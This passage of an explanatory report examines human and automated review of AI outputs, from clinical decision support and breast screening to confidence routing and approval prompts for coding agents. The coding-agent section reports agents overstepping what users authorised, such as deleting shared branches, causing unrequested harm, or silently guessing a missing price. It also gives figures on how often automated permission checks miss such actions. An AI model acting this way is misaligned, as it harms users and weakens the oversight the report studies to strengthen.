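Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed patients' health instead of relying on the notes alone. They randomly gave AI Consult to 52 of 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment counted as failed if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered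 a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians judged each reported case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) were 23% lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither result is clear evidence of a difference.

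The uneven spread of patients across clinics may explain the reversal. In the earlier study, Penda had split the clinicians within each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues describe no such step, and the numbers were very uneven. The Kawangware clinic had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw comparison is partly a comparison of clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

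| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (harder cases) | 30 of 1,000 fail (3.0%) | 16 of 400 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic B (easier cases) | 3 of 400 fail (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 fail (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 fail (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 fail (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the group with the tool still has more failures overall because most of its patients went to the clinic with the harder cases. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A few busy clinicians with unusually ill patients could have a similar effect.

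The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer comparison, but as in the Saudi sepsis trial, the benefit appears only after adjustment. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which could give the impression that fewer patients in the group with the tool had a failure, when eight more did than in the group without it.

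Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a drop from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to confirm a more modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Earlier experience with AI Consult may also have narrowed the gap. All the clinics had used its first version, and the trial began four days after the previous study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably already learned from it.

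The notes did improve. In 2,000 reviewed visits, the odds that a panel of physicians would consider the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it. The odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial.

### A thousand red alerts

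The panel also reviewed the model's advice in 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. These results compare well with those of hospital monitors, but the panel rated the advice, not whether each problem deserved an interruption. Errors in these notes are also far more common than sepsis among hospital patients, which makes it easier to keep the share of false alerts low.

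Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases. The panel judged 71.6% of their responses unjustified, and the counts in the paper's flow diagram show where these came from:

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Response judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The 71.6% is not a count of harmed patients. More than two-thirds of the unjustified responses were partial. A clinician might correct a dose but skip a recommended test, and the panel could call that unjustified even if she had dealt with the most urgent problem. The patient may also have refused the test or been unable to pay for it, which the notes might not mention. The physicians on the panel also saw the model's advice, which may have swayed them.

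Even so, the panel thought clinicians who ignored an alert completely had a good reason in only 18 of 232 cases, which suggests they weren't mainly rejecting bad advice. Lack of time may be part of the explanation, since Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas in the earlier study Penda coached and ranked clinicians on their unresolved alerts.

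### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

The two Penda studies can both be right. In the first, the tool prevented about seven treatment errors per 100 visits. If one such error in 20 leads to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent about 3.6 failures per 1,000 patients, which is within the trial's range and too few for it to detect. Most primary care patients get better even if their treatment is not ideal, and some mistakes, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, may do harm only years later.

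Patients' behavior after a visit can also be a misleading measure of its quality. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If so, a tool that reduces unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions might lead more patients to seek care elsewhere.

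The notes may also have improved more than the care did. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with less training than physicians wrote a plan for each patient, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. Academic physicians, working from the notes, also rated the plans for 59 patients, chosen because the treating physician had seen serious problems in the first plan or a large difference between the two.

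| Who rated the plans | Original plans with an error | Change after the model's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who saw the patients (450 patients) | 64% | −0.9 points |
| Physicians who saw the patients (the 59 selected) | 93% | −3.6 points |
| Academic physicians reading the notes (the same 59) | 63% | −15.8 points |

Only the last change was statistically significant. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model had recommended more care. The ratings alone don't show whether the academic physicians understood the long-term risks better or the physicians on site knew that the extra treatment would not work for these patients.

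Laboratory tests are a more objective measure. After reading the model's comments, the health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia, of which one (about 4%) was positive, although 11% of the patients in the anaemia sample had abnormal results. Treatment for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia did not improve significantly. The health workers still said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. At Penda, all the clinicians who answered a survey said the same of AI Consult. Their satisfaction is valuable, but it is poor evidence that patients benefit.

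The Nigerian results may not apply to Penda. The health workers' plans never reached the patients, and Abaluck and colleagues tested a prototype without Penda's months of adjustment and coaching. But both tools depend on what the clinician writes down. If she doesn't ask about a symptom, the model can't warn her about what it might mean. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physicians' descriptions of the patients instead, its advice on tests moved somewhat closer to the physicians' decisions, but its advice on medicines hardly changed. So incomplete notes were only part of the problem. A letters office could avoid that part by giving the checking model the citizen's original letter as well as the clerk's reply.

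### What a wrong alert costs

When the clinician makes the final decision, wrong advice can harm the patient only if the clinician follows it, but this safeguard appears to be weak. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 uses of AI Consult's first version. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations (58%) ended up wholly or partly in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

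These percentages probably exaggerate how readily clinicians accept bad advice. When the researchers reviewed the cases rated as major safety concerns, they found that in most of them the model had failed to flag, or had endorsed, a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Such advice ends up in the final notes if the clinician does nothing, while following good advice usually requires her to change something. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result. Still, the tool reduced a risk to the patient in 118 visits, less than twice the 67 visits with harmful advice in the final notes.

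The Nigerian health workers were not good at filtering advice either. They chose only slightly better than chance, since 58% of the changes they adopted brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all the changes the model recommended.

Even an alert that the clinician rejects takes time. In Penda's first study of the new version, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, although in the later trial it was 11 minutes in both groups. Bad advice can also make users trust the tool less. Penda's clinicians told researchers that they lost confidence in the first version when its advice did not fit their clinics, such as when it suggested a drug they could not get. They may then have ignored good advice as well.

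An office can estimate whether such a checker would help:

share of bad letters = h × (1 − d × c) + (1 − h) × f × s

Here h is the share of letters that the clerks get wrong, d is the share of those that the model flags, and c is the chance that a clerk then corrects the error. In the second half, which covers the harm, f is the share of correct letters that the model flags, and s is the chance that the clerk then changes a correct letter to a wrong one.

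Suppose the clerks write 1,000 letters a day and get ten wrong. The model flags 80% of wrong letters and 10% of correct ones, like the detector described earlier, and the clerks fix 90% of the wrong letters it flags. That removes 7.2 wrong letters a day. But the model also flags 99 correct letters. If the clerks introduce errors into 2% of these, about five wrong letters go out each day, half as many as before. If they introduce errors into 10%, nearly 13 go out, and the office would be better off without the model.

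Now suppose the clerks got 35% of the letters wrong, roughly the rate of diagnostic errors at Penda without the tool. The same model would help them correct 252 letters a day and wrongly flag only 65. Even if they introduced errors into all 65, far fewer letters with errors would go out, so this arrangement suits work that people often get wrong.

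## Swedish breast screening: deciding which cases need a second reader

Penda added an AI check to work that clinicians used to do alone. In European breast screening, two radiologists already read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), although many countries have too few radiologists. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI system selected the mammograms that needed a second reader. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers.

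### Two readers and a consensus meeting

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading for organised screening programmes, with a way to settle disagreements. In Norway, two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give only 1s, the woman gets a normal result. If either gives a 2 or more, they discuss whether to recall her for further tests. If they can't agree, they ask a third radiologist. The second reading is a check, and the discussion is an escalation. A recorded score triggers the discussion, so it doesn't depend on anyone asking for help.

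Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 Norwegian women. Screening found 3,024 cancers, and in 697 of these (23%) one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal. A single reader would therefore have found about 2,676 on average. The second reader added about 348, or one for every 1,400 extra readings.

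Two careful readers still miss some of the same cancers. If their misses were independent, these figures would imply that each reader misses about 13% of the visible cancers and that both miss only about 50. But 735 women whose mammograms both readers had passed were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Many of those cancers were probably invisible at the time. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists who re-examined 119 such mammograms in Switzerland found visible signs of cancer in 31%. The same share in Norway would mean that both readers missed about 230 visible cancers, more than four times the number expected if their misses were independent. Hindsight makes faint signs easier to see, so the true gap may be smaller.

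The people in the meetings also make mistakes. They dismissed about 30,000 of some 50,000 cases, and 117 of the women whose cases they dismissed were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening.

### How MASAI routes a mammogram

The Swedish trial is called MASAI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe its workflow. An AI system called Transpara gives each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determines how many radiologists read it:

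| AI score | Readers | What the AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| Top 1% | Two | The same, plus a flag for extra-high risk |

Radiologists see the score from the start, but the marks stay hidden until they switch them on. Their instructions are to read the images themselves before doing so. This is a partial form of cognitive forcing. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the readers, so that they would look harder where cancer is common and recall fewer healthy women where it is rare. However, a wrong low score could make a reader less careful, and radiologists in the earlier mammogram experiment often followed wrong advice.

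The radiologists decided whether to recall a woman, and they could take a difficult case to a consensus meeting. They were instructed to recall every woman with the extra-high flag unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they did not follow the AI blindly. The software failed to produce a score for 342 women, and their examinations went through ordinary double reading.

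### More cancers from fewer readings

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to the new workflow or to double reading without AI. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, but rolled a die before each session to choose it. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found no drop in cancer detection, as Sánchez notes. Hernström and colleagues then reported on the whole trial, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, added the last two rows below:

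| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no increase in false alarms.

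Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They matter here because more than nine in ten women in the AI group had only one reader. If that reader misses a cancer that a second would have spotted, the woman gets a normal result and the count of cancers found at screening leaves hers out. Some missed cancers soon grow large enough to notice, so a workflow that had removed a useful check should lead to more interval cancers.

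The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the new workflow passed narrowly. Cancers that no reader could have seen also make this comparison less sensitive to reading errors. If only 31% of interval cancers are reading errors, as in the Swiss sample, an 18% rise in the total, the pessimistic end of the range, could mean nearly 60% more reading errors, though the best estimate is still a small improvement.

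The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Radiologists might have found some at the next screening, when treatment could have been harder, while others might never have harmed the woman. The additional cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. Results from the next round of screening would help settle whether it was.

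MASAI's results also don't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of dropping second readings. The marks may have revealed enough cancers to make up for those that a second reader would have caught. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, allows a rough estimate of that loss. The version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so about 13% would have gone to a single reader, or about 34 in a group with 262 cancers. The workflow would lose four of these if a single reader misses 12% of them, and 17 if all 34 were so faint that only one reader in two would notice them. Both numbers are well below the 76 gained. The loss in MASAI could have been somewhat larger, because only 7.2% of examinations got a score of 10, although the developer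 had intended about a tenth.

The European guidelines remain more cautious. In July 2026, they suggested double reading with AI support but advised against single reading with AI support, and rated the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low.

### A second look in Germany

In the German study PRAIM, two radiologists still read every mammogram. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged 57% of the examinations as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

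Alerts are rare because they appear only when the radiologist and the AI disagree. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, or about one for every 117 women. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts shown. Another radiologist also read each mammogram and may have caught some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues' claim that they would otherwise have been missed is probably too strong.

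The normal tags were usually right. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 women in the AI group whose examinations had this tag, and 20 of them had cancer. Letting the AI clear these examinations alone would have spared the other 1,885 women a recall but would have missed the 20 cancers.

That estimate may be too low. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the normal tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. In the AI group, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged normal, compared with 2.3 in the control group. The tag may have made them overlook cancers, but the difference is weak evidence of this because only 45 cancers were found in examinations tagged normal and there was no random assignment.

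The lack of random assignment also complicates the main result. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and could see the normal tag in their worklist before they chose. Some read the normal examinations there and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. As a result, the AI group contained more easy cases. The researchers had to change their planned analysis and give more weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group:

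| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in detection and removed a 16% increase in recalls. It accounts for which radiologists read the mammogram and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. But if radiologists also moved the most worrying untagged examinations to their usual software, the adjustment would not fully correct for that. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks, including one with a pretend treatment that should have had no effect, and found no sign of remaining bias. PRAIM did not yet have data on interval cancers, so it can't show whether the AI reduced them.

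Results also depend on the AI's role. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, where the AI replaced one of the two radiologists, detection rose by only 4%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, advises against averaging the trials' results because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

### Routing by confidence

An office could score its draft letters as mammograms are scored and have clerks read only those with poor scores. This design depends on how well the score ranks the wrong drafts. Suppose 30 of the day's 1,000 drafts are wrong and clerks read the 100 with the worst scores. If the score is useless, those 100 will include about three of the wrong drafts. If it ranks wrong drafts as well as Transpara ranked the cancers that Norwegian screening had found, they will include about 26.

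Language models can state how confident they are in an answer, but this is often a poor guide. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested it on 16 AI systems with 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a clinician reviewed every case below a certain confidence:

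reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of accepted cases that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. A threshold passed only if a cautious lower estimate of reliability reached 76%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
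|---|---|---|
| Right without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Right in the half of cases with the highest confidence | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Share of cases sent for review to reach the target | 39.2% | 29.6% |

The two systems are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases because its confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence ranked the answers, so a buyer who compares only accuracy would miss the difference in reviews.

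The exact gap is less certain than it looks, partly because some systems use only a few confidence values, so their available thresholds are far apart. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen ranked its answers better. But 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold was far stricter than necessary. Also, no clinicians reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% right, but low-confidence cases may be harder than average, and a reviewer who sees the system's answer may follow it. Sonnet 5's threshold would still pass if reviewers got only 68% right, while GPT-5.4's would require at least 81%.

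Even Sonnet 5 ranked its answers by confidence rather poorly. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a score like that, the clerks who read 100 drafts would find roughly eight of the 30 errors, assuming that confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong drafts.

The right threshold also depends on how much an error costs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simple rule, which amounts to reviewing an item when:

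chance of error > r + k / L

Here r is the chance that the item is still wrong after review, k is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error. Suppose a review costs €1 and leaves 0.5% of drafts wrong. If a wrong refund costs €50, clerks should review any refund letter with more than a 2.5% chance of error. If a letter with wrong opening hours costs €5, the threshold rises to 20.5%. With a single threshold, clerks would waste time reviewing some letters and miss too many errors in others.

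### Errors with high confidence

Routing by confidence can't catch errors the system is sure about. In Chatrath and colleagues' test, the Gemini models reported 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro was wrong about a quarter of the time in the half of cases where it was most confident, and reviewing every case was the only way to reach the target. In MASAI, one radiologist still looks for cancer in a scan with a score of 2, whereas nobody would check a wrong draft with high confidence if the office sent such drafts out unread.

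Here too, the clerks' corrections would not reveal the errors in drafts they don't read. Suppose that each day they read the 300 drafts with the lowest confidence and find 20 errors, while the other 700 go out with ten. If a clerk also reads a random 35 of those 700 each day, she will have read 700 after 20 working days and found about ten errors, if she misses none. The office can then estimate that about ten bad replies go out every day, and look for what the errors have in common. She shouldn't know which drafts had high confidence, because she may skim them, as the German radiologists may have done with examinations tagged normal.

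A simulation of payment errors in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, suggests that reading unflagged cases also makes a workflow less dependent on the detector. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) varied the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged from 60% to 100%. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions reached their error target. When staff also gave unflagged cases their ordinary review, between 25 and 27 did.

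Random second readings would work less well in breast screening because cancers are rare among low-scored mammograms. By the earlier estimate, radiologists would have to do about 3,000 to 12,000 second readings to find one more cancer. MASAI could instead use medical records and Sweden's cancer registry, which showed which women had cancer whether or not screening had found it. An office has no register of its wrong replies, and a citizen who gets a wrong deadline may never complain.

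The trial had other advantages that most offices lack. It had more than 100,000 cases, and that many were needed because interval cancers affect fewer than two women in 1,000. The task stayed the same: radiologists read standard images from one make of machine and decided whether to recall the woman. Most of the 16 radiologists read over 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had more than five years' experience, so a single reading by one of them was still a strong check.

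The researchers also used the same version of the AI throughout, and published the interval cancer results in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined. The Norwegian study found that a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but still to only about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version may well work better, but MASAI did not test it. An office whose language model changes every few months needs to know much sooner whether the current version works well, and second readings of randomly chosen cases can show this within weeks.

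## Coding agents: asking people to approve every action

The makers of coding agents, programs that write and run software for a user, at first required the user to approve almost every action. This check was less selective than the one in MASAI, where software picked out the mammograms that needed a second reader. People approve nearly all of the agents' requests, and in one large experiment they approved six of every seven dangerous commands.

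### How approval prompts work

A user gives a coding agent a task in ordinary language, such as "Find out why the appeal deadlines are a day late and fix it." The agent reads some files, takes an action, such as editing a file or running a test, and uses the result to choose the next one. It may take hundreds of actions before it reports that it has finished. Many are shell commands, which are lines of text that tell the computer what to do. A short command can run a test or delete a database.

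An approval prompt interrupts this loop. The software shows the proposed action and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before running commands or changing files. Code review, in which a developer reads the finished changes, can miss a command that deletes data or sends a file elsewhere, because the command may leave no trace in the code.

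Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without much scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So did 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing the risks did not seem to help either. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). These habits are self-reported, and a quick approval can be sensible for a familiar, harmless command.

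### Why people question plans but approve commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of prompts for single actions. When the agent presents a plan for the whole task, users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rejection rate for single actions.

The 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of actions if 97 in 100 were fine. The refusal rate is also a poor measure of safety. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and users stop 13.6% of those, as people did in the experiment described below. Out of 100,000 prompts, users would refuse 3,000, and only about 14 of those would be dangerous. The rest would be actions the user didn't want for some other reason. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood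 the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky command.

Part of the gap between plans and actions probably comes from how often people see each. A developer may read one plan for a task and then get dozens of prompts while the agent carries it out. After a long run of harmless commands, clicking "approve" becomes a habit, much as nurses stop hurrying to monitors whose alarms are usually false.

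The user also sees more at stake in a plan than in a single command. A bad plan can waste a whole afternoon, and she knows better than anyone what she wanted. Most commands are routine, and refusing one holds up the work.

Plans are also easier to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the most common prompt, a raw command on one line, gives the least. Someone who sees a command that starts a script can't tell from it what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown the command but not its effect on the files. (Some reports involved both.)

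Nobody has properly separated these explanations. The experiment supports the first, because people caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. But they missed about five in six even early on, so fewer prompts alone would not have made them good reviewers. Wu and colleagues' survey provides some support for the importance of clear information. Developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without scrutiny, though they may just be more careful people.

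Users who approve plans are not necessarily a better safeguard against dangerous actions. Many rejected plans may have been safe, and Anthropic's experiment did not include a dangerous step hidden in a plan. A plan also can't show what the agent will do when something unexpected happens.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

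The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which a second language model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate did not fall.

Anthropic sells the product and was about to make the automated check the default setting, so it had an interest in this result. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they could not lose their own code, and some may have wanted mainly to finish and get paid. A developer connected to her company's customer database might check a delete command more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

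These limits probably make people look worse than they are, but real developers would have to be more than six times as alert as the testers to match the automated check. The more serious doubt is whether the check does as well on real work, where a dangerous action may look like a reasonable next step. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 real actions in which its employees' agents had overstepped, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the automated checks in three products and found that they missed 54% to 93% of out-of-bounds actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

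### What the person adds to the automated check

A company might hope to get the benefit of both by having a person approve whatever the automated check lets through. The experiment allows a rough estimate of what that would achieve, because Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two stopped a command. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
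|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check missed 116 commands, and people stopped six of them. They would have stopped about 16 (13.6%) if their chance of noticing a command had nothing to do with whether the check caught it. Together, people and the check stopped 943 commands, so adding people raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

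A shortfall this large would happen by chance less than once in 100 such experiments. The testers did not see the check's verdicts, so the check can't have made them less careful. More likely, some harmful commands looked harmless, and both the testers and the check missed them. On the scale in THERP, the nuclear method, the dependence between the two has a weight of about 0.6, above the level labelled "high".

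The time needed to gain that extra 0.6 points depends on how many harmless actions people have to review. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a year, 1,000 of them dangerous, and each dangerous action that goes through costs €1,000. The check alone would stop about 890. A person who also reviewed every action would stop about six more, saving the company €5,700. At five seconds per prompt, this would take her 1,389 hours, so her work would be worth about €4 an hour.

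People may add more than this in real work. Anthropic's 52 real cases came partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so some people catch such actions when they know the project. If the check missed some of the actions that employees refused, the overlap on real work is smaller than the experiment suggests. A company can test this by recording which actions its developers refuse and running the check on them.

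### Fewer interruptions

According to Anthropic, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Without an automated check, those sessions would have had no check at all. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that someone who keeps approving the same kind of action may be tired of being asked. Software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference.

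The design that replaced constant prompts, which Anthropic calls auto mode, sorts actions by what they could do:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | Goes ahead |
| Editing files within the project | Goes ahead, because the user can review the change and undo it |
| Other actions, such as most shell commands | Go to the automated check |

The check looks for actions that are irreversible, send information outside the company, weaken security or affect other people's work. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete the shared copies on the server. The check would block this because the deletion is permanent and her vague request may have referred only to the copies on her own machine.

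When the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries something safer. The user may never hear about the block. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code escalates to the user and resumes asking for approval.

The rule makes each interruption more informative. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions before the check wrongly blocked 20 of them. Three blocks in a row are a sign that the agent keeps trying something the check won't allow, or that the check has misunderstood the task. In either case, the user can help because she knows what she wanted.

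False alarms also do less harm here than on a hospital ward. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the check stops 83% of dangerous actions, it blocks about five actions in 1,000, and four of the five are harmless. A nurse would soon distrust such an alarm, but the agent gets around most false alarms by finding another way to do the job.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, a language model rated the harm, and the flagged sessions were not a random sample.

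Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. That advice makes sense only if the reviewer does much better than the testers did. She would need few such requests, time to examine each one, and a description of what will change.

### Helping people find an agent's errors

Better information might help people oversee agents, but it is hard to design. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks on websites and records its steps with screenshots. Users can edit its plan before it starts, watch it work and take over at any point.

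In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. The plan for this task could have been sensible, since the problem arose only when the agent failed to find a price. Participants also found the record of steps long and repetitive.

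The second study therefore tested three kinds of summary of a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a citation summary explained the answer with links to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, only two of them with wrong answers, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. But participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did badly.

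In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record and compared this with the original display:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48, which could easily be chance. Participants found errors faster, but those who missed them were more confident that nothing was wrong. People with that confidence are less likely to ask a colleague or look again.

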